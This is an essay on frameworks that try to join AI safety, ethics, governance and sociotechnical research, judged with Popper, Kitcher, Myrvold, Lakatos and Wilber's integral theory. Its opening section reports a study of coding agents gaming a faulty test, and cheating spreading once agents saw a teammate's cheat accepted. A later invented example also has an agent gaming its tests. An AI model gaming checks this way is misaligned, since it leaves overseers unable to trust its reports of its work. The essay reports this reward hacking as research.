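# Frameworks that claim to integrate every perspective on AI risk, and how they fail

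## The views on AI risk and the frameworks that try to join them

AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence may do, from an unfair decision on a job application to a system that people can no longer control. No single discipline covers it, and most research belongs to one of four bodies of work: AI safety, AI ethics, AI governance and sociotechnical research. Researchers in these four areas come from different traditions, trust different kinds of evidence and sometimes give incompatible advice. An integrating framework is a scheme whose authors claim that it gives each of several rival views a place. Some of these schemes come from philosophy and systems science and are decades older than the current debate about AI. Others are lists, reports and forecasting projects made specifically for AI.

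### The four bodies of work

AI safety is research on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially with very capable systems. One standard worry is reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that plans and acts with little human direction) games the check on its work instead of doing the work. Researchers mostly study this by experimenting on the models themselves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which only code that broke the instructions could pass. With one OpenAI model, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are more informative about how cheating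 spreads than about how often it starts in ordinary use.

AI ethics research studies the questions of justice, rights and accountability that AI systems raise, especially systems already in use. Discrimination in hiring is a central concern, and researchers typically look for it with audits. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended interviews for candidates with White names more often, by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of candidates with Black names.

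AI governance is the study and design of the laws, standards and institutions that bind the makers and users of AI. People in this field often worry that a rule exists on paper but is not enforced, and their evidence is the record of its enforcement. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to conduct and publish a "bias audit". *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first such law in the world and notes that the audit covers only unequal results by race and gender. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's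 staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found almost none.

Sociotechnical researchers hold that harm arises from technology, people and institutions acting together, so nobody can assess one of them alone. They tend to study people using AI systems. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people read five résumés at a time and picked three candidates to interview, sometimes with recommendations from simulated AI software. Without recommendations, or with ones that favoured neither group, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the software favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time.

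The four overlap. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers under slightly different headings (technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative), and 77 of them identified with more than one area. According to the paper, AI safety and AI ethics both took shape as fields from the mid-2010s. Safety began with the problem of making systems do what people intend, and drew on warnings that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Ethics grew as systems already in use did visible harm. Vaid's experiments show how much the division between the two camps has blurred. The same model behaved well or badly depending on what its teammates had got away with, which is close to a sociotechnical finding, although the teams included no people.

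### Emphasis and contradiction in one case

Suppose a firm lets a language model screen job applications and has a recruiter read its recommendations. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face a lawsuit alleging that its job-screening software discriminates against Black applicants, women and older workers (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

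A safety researcher might ask whether the firm's model follows its instructions when an automated score rewards a shortcut. An ethics researcher might ask whether it treats equal candidates equally. The model could pass either test and fail the other, so neither result contradicts the other. The researchers differ in emphasis and may compete for the firm's budget, but the firm can run both tests and combine the results.

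Other differences are about facts, such as which way the models lean. To set a realistic level of bias for one version of their simulated software, Wilson and colleagues measured bias in three language models that score how well a résumé matches a job description. Those models preferred White candidates to Black ones in about 83% of cases. Gao and colleagues found much smaller gaps in recent models, and in the opposite direction. The figures are on different scales, and the set-ups differ. The first models compared résumés that also listed racial and ethnic student groups, while the second gave a yes or no to one candidate at a time, with only the name to suggest race. Each result may be right about its own set-up, but the firm's manager cannot accept both as the answer to whether this software puts Black applicants at a disadvantage, so somebody has to test it.

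The views also conflict over causes. Wilson and colleagues note that official guidance on AI in hiring favours a "human in the loop", someone who can review or change the software's decision. This reduces bias only if reviewers correct the software. In the experiment they mostly passed its bias on, sometimes even when they thought the recommendations were poor. The task was a simulation with a four-minute limit, and an experienced recruiter with more time might do better. Still, the same recruiter cannot both correct the software's bias and pass it on, and which of these happens affects how useful it is to audit the software. An audit catches most of the harm if recruiters copy the software, but it is a poor guide to who gets an interview if they overrule it.

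Some conflicts are over values. Gao and colleagues hold that a screening tool that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. A person who thinks employers ought to make up for past exclusion could welcome the same three-point gap. A larger audit would measure the gap more precisely but would not settle that dispute.

Even factual disputes can stall if the sides distrust each other's methods. Bo and colleagues asked respondents how useful various methods would be for studying four AI risks. Sociotechnical researchers clearly preferred studies with human subjects to methods without them, such as automated benchmarks. That preference was significantly weaker among technical researchers, one of whom told the interviewers that qualitative evidence was perhaps easier to manipulate than numbers. Anyone who writes a synthesis takes a side on which methods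 to trust, if only by choosing what to cite.

Two views can be combined only where both could be true and a person could act on both. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) want safety and ethics researchers to work together on shared problems, but they concede that some disagreements are irreducible and that the two fields may propose incompatible interventions. They leave open how to settle those cases and call for a classification of disagreements that would show where bridging has to stop and negotiation has to start.

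### Why people want a synthesis

One motive for a common framework is the scarcity of resources. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the quarrel between safety and ethics as in large part a struggle over limited funding and public attention. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars, while another had lost the grant for a study of people using AI, which would have cost an estimated 300,000 dollars. A third said of a conference meant for both camps that "the safety groups have money and presence". A funder with a fixed budget has to weigh such projects against each other, and a common framework promises a way to do it.

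Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety also duplicate each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that they rediscover ideas from the other field without citing them, and that problems between the two fields go unstudied. Both fields, for example, try to explain how a model arrives at its output. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold someone to account after a system has failed, and safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure, but many of the techniques are the same.

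Policymakers cannot legislate from four literatures at once. After a summit in 2023, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to give them a shared scientific picture. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and its advisers include nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition openly leaves them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. An official dealing with discriminatory hiring software would therefore need another source.

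Some of the people a synthesis would unite are wary of it. Bo and colleagues interviewed a sociotechnical researcher who wanted each side to acknowledge the other's perspective but did not expect the fields to "just flatten their differences completely".

### Taxonomy, framework, theory and metatheory

The standard for judging an integrating framework depends on its type, and the usual names for the types are used loosely. The simplest type is a taxonomy, a set of categories for sorting items. For example, problems with hiring software could be sorted into "bias", "misuse" and "malfunction". A taxonomy by itself makes no predictions. It works if every important item fits into a category and if two people who sort the same incident choose the same category.

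For the more ambitious sorts, the clearest guide is Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people govern shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Scholars, she found, used "framework", "theory" and "model" almost interchangeably. Ostrom (2011), in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, separates them by how specific they are:

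- A framework identifies the elements that any theory of a subject has to include, and the general relations among them. For a fishery these include who fishes, with what gear, what they know about the stock, and who bears the costs.
- A theory picks out the elements that matter for a particular question and adds assumptions about them, enough to explain what happens and to predict outcomes.
- A model makes the assumptions exact for a few variables. Ostrom's example is a resource that anyone may harvest without limit. The model predicts a race to use it up, and field studies and laboratory experiments strongly support the prediction where harvesters cannot communicate or make rules together.

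The hiring case allows a toy version. A framework for it would be a list of questions: who chose the software, what the recruiter sees, how much time the recruiter has, who pays for a wrong rejection. A theory might be that recruiters copy recommendations because checking them takes time, from which it follows that recruiters with more time would copy less. For a model, let the recruiter copy the software with probability *f* and otherwise choose between a White and a non-White candidate at even odds. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that favour the White candidate. White candidates then win a share *s* of the final choices, where

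*s* = *f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) / 2

If wholly biased software (*r* = 1) leads to *s* = 0.9, the top of the range that Wilson and colleagues report, then *f* must be 0.8. For software with *r* = 0.83, the model then predicts *s* ≈ 0.76. An experiment that found 0.6 would refute the model and count somewhat against the theory. It would not count against the framework, which is a list of questions and makes no predictions.

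Ostrom counts game theory, transaction cost theory and several others as compatible with her own framework, which she calls a "metatheoretical language". This compatibility is not a defect, because it lets analysts state rival theories in the same terms and compare them. It is fair to ask whether a framework leads people to questions they would otherwise have missed. But the success of a theory stated in this language is poor evidence for the framework, since a rival theory would have fitted it as well.

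A metatheory, which is a theory about other theories, goes further than a shared language. A modest example would be the claim that researchers' training determines which evidence of AI harm they accept. The survey by Bo and colleagues is the kind of evidence that bears on this claim. As with any theory, some possible observation must be able to count against a metatheory.

### Five ways to fail

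An integrating framework can fail to do what its authors claim, or it can distort the views it includes. It helps to distinguish the following failures, because a framework may have only one of them.

- It may sort without explaining: every claim about AI risk gets a box, and nobody can work out from the boxes what will happen or why.
- It may fit every outcome, and so be unfalsifiable, in which case biased screening software and unbiased software would both count as confirmation.
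- Its authors may flatten disagreement, either by presenting conflicting claims as compatible parts or by replacing them with an average that nobody holds.
- They may rank their critics, which means answering an objection by placing the objector at a lower stage of understanding.
- They may hide a boundary judgement, a decision about what and who counts as part of the system under study, as an assessor would who examined the screening software and left out the recruiter without telling the reader.

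## How to test whether a synthesis explains anything

A scheme that only sorts claims about AI risk, or that fits any outcome, can be hard to tell from one that explains something, because its supporters can cite just as many cases that agree with it. Philosophers of science have worked on this problem for about a century, mostly with physics and psychology in mind, and some of their tests can be done with pencil and paper.

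### What a claim forbids

The philosopher of science Karl Popper ran into the problem as a student in Vienna in 1919. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) describes friends who admired Karl Marx, Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler because their theories seemed able to explain practically everything. Adler, a psychologist, traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper worked with children in Adler's guidance clinics and once told him about a case that did not seem to fit the theory. Adler immediately explained it by inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. If Adler had interpreted every earlier case through the theory, as he did this one, those cases showed only that he could apply the theory to them.

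In Popper's best example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation, the redirection of a drive towards something socially valued. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory ruled out.

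Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun's edge should look slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. If the photographs had shown no shift, the theory would have been wrong. Popper adds in a footnote that classical physics can yield about half the shift if light is assumed to behave like a stream of projectiles. So at least three results were possible, and Einstein's theory allowed only one.

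Popper concluded that "the more a theory forbids, the better it is." A confirmation counts only if people who did not hold the theory would have expected a different result. Popper also wanted psychoanalysts to agree beforehand on which observations would refute their theory, and doubted that they had ever discussed the question.

Popper also noticed that admirers of these theories attributed disbelief to class interest or to repressions that still needed analysis. This is an early case of ranking critics, and it makes a theory even harder to refute, because every objection becomes something else the theory explains.

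Early versions of Marxism made testable predictions. According to Popper, these failed, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed again. A framework's early predictions therefore don't show that its current version rules anything out, which is worth checking separately.

Popper still saw value in untestable ideas. He expected much of what Freud and Adler said to matter one day in a testable psychology, and he pointed out that Newton's explanation of the tides by the moon's gravity grew out of astrological lore. But observations that merely fit an untestable idea do not support it.

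### The same point in numbers

Hardly any claim about AI risk forbids an outcome outright. Most make some outcomes likelier than others, and probability can express that.

Take again the toy theory that recruiters copy hiring software to save time. Suppose that a firm uses software biased towards White applicants, and now gives its recruiters more time. The gap in interviews could narrow, stay the same, widen or reverse. Let the theory give a probability of 0.7 to a narrower gap and 0.1 to each of the other outcomes. The competitor is a scheme on which technology, people and institutions all shape one another. Its supporters could account for any of the four outcomes equally well, so a fair reading gives each of them 0.25. (All these numbers are invented.)

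| What happens to the gap | Theory | Scheme | Theory divided by scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| It narrows | 0.7 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| It stays the same | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| It widens | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| It reverses | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

If the gap narrows, the result favours the theory over the scheme by 2.8 to 1. If it narrows at three independent firms, the ratios multiply to 2.8 × 2.8 × 2.8, or about 22 to 1. Under Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, the new odds are the earlier odds multiplied by this figure. Someone who had thought the theory a tenth as probable as the scheme should now think it about twice as probable.

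A miss multiplies the odds for the theory by 0.4, so one hit and one miss nearly cancel out (2.8 × 0.4 = 1.12). If all four outcomes are equally common, four firms will on average produce one hit and three misses, which together count against the theory by more than 5 to 1. The theory's author has taken a risk, while the scheme's author has taken none and so gains little even when the theory fails.

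Supporters of the scheme may object that they also expected the gap to narrow. They can make that prediction in advance, but the four probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot also expect the gap to widen. The calculation also has weaknesses. Three firms that bought the same software and sent their recruiters on the same course are closer to one test than to three, and 0.25 is a generous figure for a scheme whose author never gave any probabilities.

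### Explanation as unification

Someone who proposes a synthesis may reply that it is meant to show how scattered facts are connected, not to make predictions. This reply has a serious theory of explanation behind it. On the older "covering law" model, to explain an event is to deduce it from premises that include a law of nature. *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher 1981) develops the alternative view that to explain is to unify, which means deriving many facts by using the same few patterns of argument repeatedly.

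Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, describes one of Kitcher's favourite patterns of explanation, common descent. Two groups of organisms descend from one ancestral group, whose members had a certain trait. The trait is heritable, and nothing changed it along either line, so members of both groups have it. The pattern has blanks, and instructions that allow only the name of a trait in one blank and the names of groups in the others. Depending on how the blanks are filled, it explains why bats and whales both suckle their young or why sparrows and ostriches both have feathers.

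According to the summary of Kitcher's account in *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011), a set of patterns unifies better the more conclusions it yields, the fewer patterns it contains and the more stringent those patterns are. Stringency is roughly how hard a pattern is to fill in. Common descent, for example, can't be used to derive the price of bread. Kitcher deliberately left open how to weight the three criteria.

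Without stringency the account would fail, because a single pattern such as "God wills that *p*; whatever God wills happens; therefore *p*" can derive everything. Kitcher calls this sort of unification spurious and tests for it by removing every limit except grammar on what may fill the blanks. If the pattern can then yield any sentence at all, the remaining words were "idling". An all-purpose account of AI risk fails in the same way if its pattern is "the whole system tends towards *p*; what the whole system tends towards happens; therefore *p*".

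Gijsbers thinks the rule is both too strict and too lax. Someone who asks why a rose is red might learn that John planted it and that he plants only red roses. That seems a fair explanation, but the rule bans it because its logical form (A; if A then B; therefore B) can yield any sentence once the limits on what A and B can stand for are removed. "*x* is bigger than the moon, therefore *x* is bigger than the moon" explains nothing, but the rule allows it because the conclusion is always about something bigger than the moon, whatever replaces *x*.

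Roland's own objection is the most useful one for judging a synthesis. He takes every pattern of argument that scientists accept, puts "God willed that" in front of each premise, and adds the premise that whatever God wills happens. The new set has as many patterns as the old one, yields the same conclusions, and is exactly as hard to fill in. By Kitcher's criteria it unifies just as well, and arguably better, since all its patterns now share a common structure. A defender of Kitcher would want to remove God as superfluous, but Roland replies that on Kitcher's account one can judge what is superfluous only after choosing a set of patterns, and that choice is what is in dispute.

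A writer can use the same trick on AI risk by collecting good results from safety, ethics and governance research and prefacing each with "as an expression of the whole". The resulting scheme explains everything its parts explain. However difficult this is for Kitcher, a reader can do a simple check by deleting the preface and seeing whether any prediction changes.

Other critics dispute the link between unifying and explaining. One can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the sun's position, and one can equally well derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's position. Only the first derivation explains anything, because the pole causes the shadow. Kitcher answered that a system of knowledge that includes the second derivation is less unified overall. Gijsbers rejects this answer, and *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*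 calls the problem a "fatal deficiency". The toy model of the recruiter has the same asymmetry. One can infer the software's bias from how often White candidates win interviews and how often recruiters copy the software, but the interviews do not explain why the software is biased.

Petkov's *Explanatory unification and conceptualization* lists the further criticism that unification alone doesn't distinguish explaining from ordering or classifying. This is the central worry about integrating frameworks. Weber and Van Dyck (2002) take a middle position. They hold that some explanations unify, that others do something else, such as naming a cause, and that no kind is more fundamental than the others.

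Gijsbers prefers the version by the philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, which works by keeping score. An observed fact that we simply have to accept scores nothing, while one that follows from others earns points. Each basic hypothesis carries a penalty, which is larger for complicated hypotheses. The penalty is always greater than the credit for deriving a single fact, so a hypothesis raises the score only if it accounts for several. Gijsbers accepts this as a better theory of unification, but still not as a theory of explanation. Under this scoring, a synthesis loses points for every new term of art that doesn't help derive any facts.

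### A measure of unification

Counting patterns is awkward, and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold found a way round it. Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, asks whether a hypothesis makes one fact informative about another. The information that fact *p* carries about fact *q*, in bits, is

*I*(*p*, *q*) = log₂ [ Pr(*q* given *p*) / Pr(*q*) ]

This is zero if learning *p* leaves the probability of *q* where it was, and positive if it raises it. The degree to which a hypothesis *h* unifies the two facts is the information they carry about each other if *h* is true, minus the information they carry without assuming *h*:

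*U* = *I*(*p*, *q* given *h*) − *I*(*p*, *q*)

Myrvold's main example is the planet Mars, which travels round the zodiac in 1.88 years and appears to move backwards for a while every 2.14 years. In a bare version of Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the centre, Mars moves on a small circle that travels round a larger one. The astronomer may set the speed of each circle independently, so the second figure can't be calculated from the first. In Copernicus's system, Mars seems to go backwards when the earth overtakes it, so either figure can be calculated from the other, given the length of the earth's year: 1 / (1 − 1/1.88) ≈ 2.14 years.

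Myrvold measures support by the logarithm of the factor by which evidence raises a hypothesis's probability. He proves that the support from two facts together equals the sum of the support from each, plus *U*. Unification, which *U* measures, therefore counts as evidence by the ordinary rules of probability, without assuming that nature is simple.

For an invented AI case, take two facts about a firm. Its coding agent games the tests that check its work, which is a standard topic in safety research. Its hiring software, trained to imitate past recruiters, marks down applicants from a group that those recruiters used to pass over, which is a standard topic in ethics research. The hypothesis traces both to one habit: the firm optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it wants, and never checks the proxy against the real goal. Suppose that each fact has a probability of 0.5 on its own,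 with or without the hypothesis, and that without it they have nothing to do with each other. Under the hypothesis, learning that the agent games its tests raises the probability of biased hiring software from 0.5 to 0.8. Then

*U* = log₂ (0.8 / 0.5) − log₂ (0.5 / 0.5) ≈ 0.68 − 0 = 0.68 bits

Among 100 such firms, the hypothesis predicts that 40 will have both faults, 40 will have neither, and 20 will have just one. If the faults are unrelated, about 50 should have just one. A firm with both faults favours the hypothesis by 1.6 to 1, and a firm with only one counts against it at 0.4 to 1. The hypothesis gains its 0.68 bits by predicting that firms with only one fault are rare, which again is what Popper required.

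If we replace the hypothesis with an umbrella label and call both faults "sociotechnical harms", nobody has a reason to move from 0.5, and log₂ (0.5 / 0.5) is zero. Asserting both facts together doesn't help either. Given "*p* and *q*", each fact is already certain, so learning one can't change the probability of the other, and Myrvold shows that a bare conjunction of unrelated facts scores zero.

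For the same reason, a fully detailed theory that entails both facts also scores zero, as Copernicus's system does once all its numbers are filled in. One has to apply the measure to a theory that still leaves some details unspecified. For a synthesis of AI risk, this means asking what its author would infer about a firm's hiring software after hearing only about the firm's coding agent.

### Does a common origin deserve extra credit?

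A rival hypothesis, that careless firms are careless about everything, could also raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and score the same 0.68 bits without mentioning proxies. A hypothesis scores well on Myrvold's measure for linking facts, whether or not it explains the link. The philosopher Marc Lange objected to this in *Bayesianism and Unification* (2004). His example was Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in packets, or quanta. An alternative hypothesis is that light does not come in packets but by coincidence always behaves as if it did. Both hypotheses make the same observations informative about one another, but according to Lange, Einstein took the evidence to support real quanta more strongly, because they give the observations a common origin.

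Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, replies with an example about coin tosses. Two reports each list the results of ten tosses, and the lists are identical. They may have come from one fair coin, from two fair coins, or from two fair coins that happened to match. Compared with the plain two-coin hypothesis, the identical lists favour the single coin by 1,024 to 1, and they favour the coincidence by exactly as much. But the coincidence started out 1,024 times less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis, so the evidence only makes the two equally probable. People are right to find the coincidence implausible, because its starting probability was so low. The evidence gives no extra support to a hypothesis for proposing a common origin.

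Lange had also asked whether a patient with two symptoms is more likely to have one disease that causes both or two diseases that cause one each. Myrvold answers that it depends on how common the diseases are. In an invented example, each of the three diseases affects one person in 1,000, independently of the others. One person in a million then has both of the separate diseases, so the single disease is 1,000 times more likely. If the separate diseases each affect one person in ten instead, one in 100 has both, and the pair is ten times more likely than the single disease, which still affects one in 1,000.

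I find no way round this for anyone who traces every AI harm to a single root.

The hypothesis that the harms share one root is more credible if it lets people predict one harm from another, or if there was already good reason to think it probable. Positing only one root does not in itself make it more credible. Myrvold allows that a promise of deeper understanding can make an idea more worth pursuing, but not that this makes it more credible. In *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid argue that Myrvold construes evidence too narrowly, and that unification can support a theory more strongly when observations from outside its intended domain are included.

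### Measuring the structure of a theory

Steven Wallis, who studies how social theories are put together, examines a theory's structure rather than the evidence for it. In *Toward a Science of Metatheory*, Wallis (2010) argues that metatheories such as Ken Wilber's, which holds that every major school of thought is partly true, are controversial because there is no agreed way to judge them. Wallis compared 21 definitions of "metatheory" and found that most were just lists, in the form "metatheory is A, B, C and D". Wallis argues that more mature fields link their concepts, so that A causes B and C.

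Wallis's measure of structure turns this into a number. Count the concepts in a theory, count those that two or more of the other concepts explain, and divide the second count by the first. A small theory of biased hiring might have four arrows:

- time pressure → copying the software
- trust in the software → copying the software
- copying the software → unequal interviews
- bias in the software → unequal interviews

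Two of the five concepts, copying and unequal interviews, have two explanations each, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. A taxonomy has no arrows and scores zero, so the measure is a quick way to spot a list presented as a theory.

The score does not depend on whether the arrows are true, so the same diagram with nonsense words in place of the concepts would also score 0.4. The score can even fall when researchers learn something. Suppose they trace the bias in the software to its training data. The diagram gains a sixth concept and a well-supported arrow, but the score drops to 2/6, or 0.33. A diagram in which every concept affects every other gets a perfect 1. With no signs or strengths on its arrows, that diagram amounts to the claim that everything is connected, which rules nothing out.

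### The defence that frameworks need not be falsifiable

People who build frameworks have a good answer to much of this criticism. A framework in Ostrom's sense makes no predictions, so it isn't a flaw that observations can't refute it.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher and colleague of Popper's, gave this answer its strongest form in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). Lakatos observed that scientists do not abandon a great theory at its first failure. They work within a research programme, which has a hard core of assumptions they agree not to give up and a protective belt of other assumptions they adjust when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers reasonably kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. It was also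 reasonable to try the same move when Mercury strayed, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, was never found, and Einstein's theory later explained the discrepancy.

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if adjustments to its theories lead to new predictions and at least some of these come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures after the event. Suppose a framework's core assumption is that software and recruiters together produce biased hiring. Researchers use it to predict that recruiters who have more time will copy the software's recommendations less often, but at one firm this doesn't happen. They add that extra time does not help where managers punish slow work. The programme progresses if they then compare firms with and without such penalties and find the difference, but it degenerates if they mention penalties only when a firm contradicts their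 theory.

This defence works only for a framework that has a belt, meaning that somebody uses it to build theories that could fail. An author who calls the framework "only a lens" when a prediction fails also cannot count successful predictions as confirmation. Lakatos set no deadline, because a degenerating programme may recover after decades. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend complained that without a time limit, the standard can never show that a programme should be abandoned. A funder can still ask what a framework has led to so far.

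### Tests that suit a framework

Even a framework that makes no predictions has to be usable by people other than its author. Wallis treats objectivity in metatheory as agreement in practice, meaning that two researchers with similar training who apply the same method to the same theories should reach the same result. A framework can be tested like a taxonomy, by having independent coders sort items into its categories and comparing their results.

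Raw agreement can mislead, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect from luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 AI incidents into "accident" and "misuse", and agree on 74. If each of them calls 80% of the incidents accidents, they would agree on 68 by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then (0.74 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the categories barely help the coders agree.

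Coverage also matters. Wallis wants a metatheoretical study to include a large share of the writings in its field. A fair check uses incidents and arguments that the framework's author did not select, and counts how many do not fit any of its categories. For arguments, it also helps to ask the people who made them whether the assigned category reflects their view. However, full coverage is easy to achieve, since a single category called "harm" covers every incident and any two coders will agree on it. The economist Kenneth Boulding, an early advocate of general systems theory, warned that theories lose content as they become more general.

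The hardest test is whether a framework leads people to findings they would otherwise have missed. One could give the framework to some research teams and a plain reading list on the same subject to others, then have judges count each team's new findings without knowing which teams had the framework. For hiring software, a framework that directs auditors to watch the recruiter as well as the program would pass if its users found biased decisions that audits of the program alone had missed. Findings that the other teams reach just as often would not count in the framework's favor, even if they fit it well.

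## Integral theory and its use on AI

Since the 1970s, the American writer Ken Wilber has worked on integral theory, a single framework for psychology, natural science, philosophy and religion. Few integrating frameworks are as ambitious, and some of its followers now apply it to AI. Most academics pay it little attention. *Wilber's post-metaphysical turn* (2011), a post on a University of Vermont blog, gives their typical response to his name as "who's he?" Much of the detailed criticism has come from the theory's own readers, who have argued for years over how Wilber built it and how he answers critics.

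### Quadrants, levels, lines, states and types

Wilber looks at every subject through two distinctions, inner against outer and individual against collective. Together they make four quadrants, each with its own pronoun. For a recruiter who reads a hiring program's recommendations, the quadrants might hold the following:

| | Inner | Outer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | "I": how far the recruiter trusts the software | "It": which candidates the recruiter picks, and how quickly |
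| Collective | "We": what recruiters at the firm regard as a good candidate | "Its": the software contract, the firm's targets, the law on audits |

*Systematizing AI Governance through the Lens of Ken Wilber's Integral Theory*, by Younas and Zeng, describes the scheme's four other elements before applying it to AI. Levels are stages of development, from a concern with survival and oneself to ever broader perspectives. Lines are the separate abilities that develop, such as cognitive, emotional and moral ability, so a gifted engineer may be more developed on one line than on another. States are passing conditions such as waking, dreaming and meditation. Types are differences that are not stages, such as personality types. Wilber introduced the full scheme in 1995 as AQAL, short for "all quadrants, all levels".

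Wilber also holds that reality consists of "holons", wholes that are themselves parts of larger wholes, as atoms are parts of molecules. The larger whole contains the smaller one and adds something, which Wilber thinks makes it better. In *Methodology and Philosophy*, a chapter of his book-length critique of Wilber, *Bald Ambition*, Jeff Meyerhoff objects that although it is a fact that molecules contain atoms, calling them better is a value judgement. Wilber takes the same step when he ranks worldviews higher for including more perspectives.

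Integral theory's quadrants are much less open to refutation than its levels. Anything a person can name is inner or outer, and individual or collective, so no discovery could reveal a fifth quadrant. The levels imply that people develop certain ways of thinking in a fixed order, which a long-term study of the same people could refute. Evidence for the levels therefore does not support the quadrants, nor is the fact that everything fits into a quadrant evidence for the levels.

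### Collecting what each field already agrees on

Wilber had to decide what to put into the scheme, from dozens of fields whose specialists disagree with each other. His solution was the "orienting generalization". Edwards (2008), in *Where Is the Method to Our Integral Madness*, reports an account of the method by Jack Crittenden, a commentator on Wilber, which has three steps:

1. Look past the disputes in each field and collect what the disputants take for granted. Developmental psychologists quarrel over the details of stages, for example, but on Wilber's account they agree that people pass through stages of some general kind.
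2. Arrange the collected truths into one coherent system. Wilber calls them "beads of knowledge" and strings them together.
3. Use the system to criticise the theories in each field for what they leave out.

An author who could do this would not have to settle any specialist dispute, and each field would already accept the point taken from it. For AI risk, one might take from safety research the point that agents sometimes game their tests, from ethics research that software trained on past decisions tends to repeat them, and from governance research that rules need enforcement. Few people in any of those fields would object.

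In a passage that Meyerhoff quotes, Wilber arranges several centuries of thought about the self so that each school becomes a partial truth inside the next. Enlightenment thinkers took the individual mind to be autonomous. Psychoanalysts placed it in the context of unconscious drives, structuralists placed the whole person within structures of language, and Heidegger placed language within worldviews. Marx and others placed worldviews within social practices, and Hegel and others placed those practices within Spirit. Meyerhoff replies that the schools would reject this arrangement. A defender of the autonomous mind would call psychoanalysis unproven, and a naturalist would say that spirit is a by-product of nature, not its setting. Wilber flattens the schools by keeping something from each but dropping the claim that set it against its neighbours.

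Meyerhoff's main charge is that Wilber does not follow his own method, which is to report what a field agrees on. Wilber instead takes a famous author from one side of a debate and leaves out the replies. He uses the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between the signifier and the signified, roughly a word and the idea it stands for, without mentioning Jacques Derrida's criticism of it. He spends a page on how precocious and influential the philosopher Friedrich Schelling was, as if that were evidence that Schelling was right. Wilber also says that *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality*, the book that set out the method, contains "a thousand hypotheses" besides the agreed truths. He says he will tell the story "as if it were simply the case", so readers cannot tell the hypotheses from the agreed truths.

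Meyerhoff also argues that nobody could follow the method. Scholars in one field leave some assumptions unquestioned because questioning them is another field's job. Psychologists who compare models of development assume that there are stages, but Meyerhoff cites a volume in which Jerome Kagan, Jerome Bruner, Carol Gilligan and others debate whether one may speak of stages at all. Natural scientists agree on more, but biologists who agree that evolution happened still disagree about what it means, and Wilber's story depends on that meaning.

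This second argument goes too far. Somebody disputes almost every conclusion, yet many are well supported. People can rely on the age of the earth without first settling the theory of knowledge. Meyerhoff does show that agreement within a field is poor evidence on a question the field does not study. For example, safety researchers might all assume that a firm will fix a flaw once it knows about it, but people who study firms are better placed to say whether that happens.

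### Edwards's defence and Edwards's complaint

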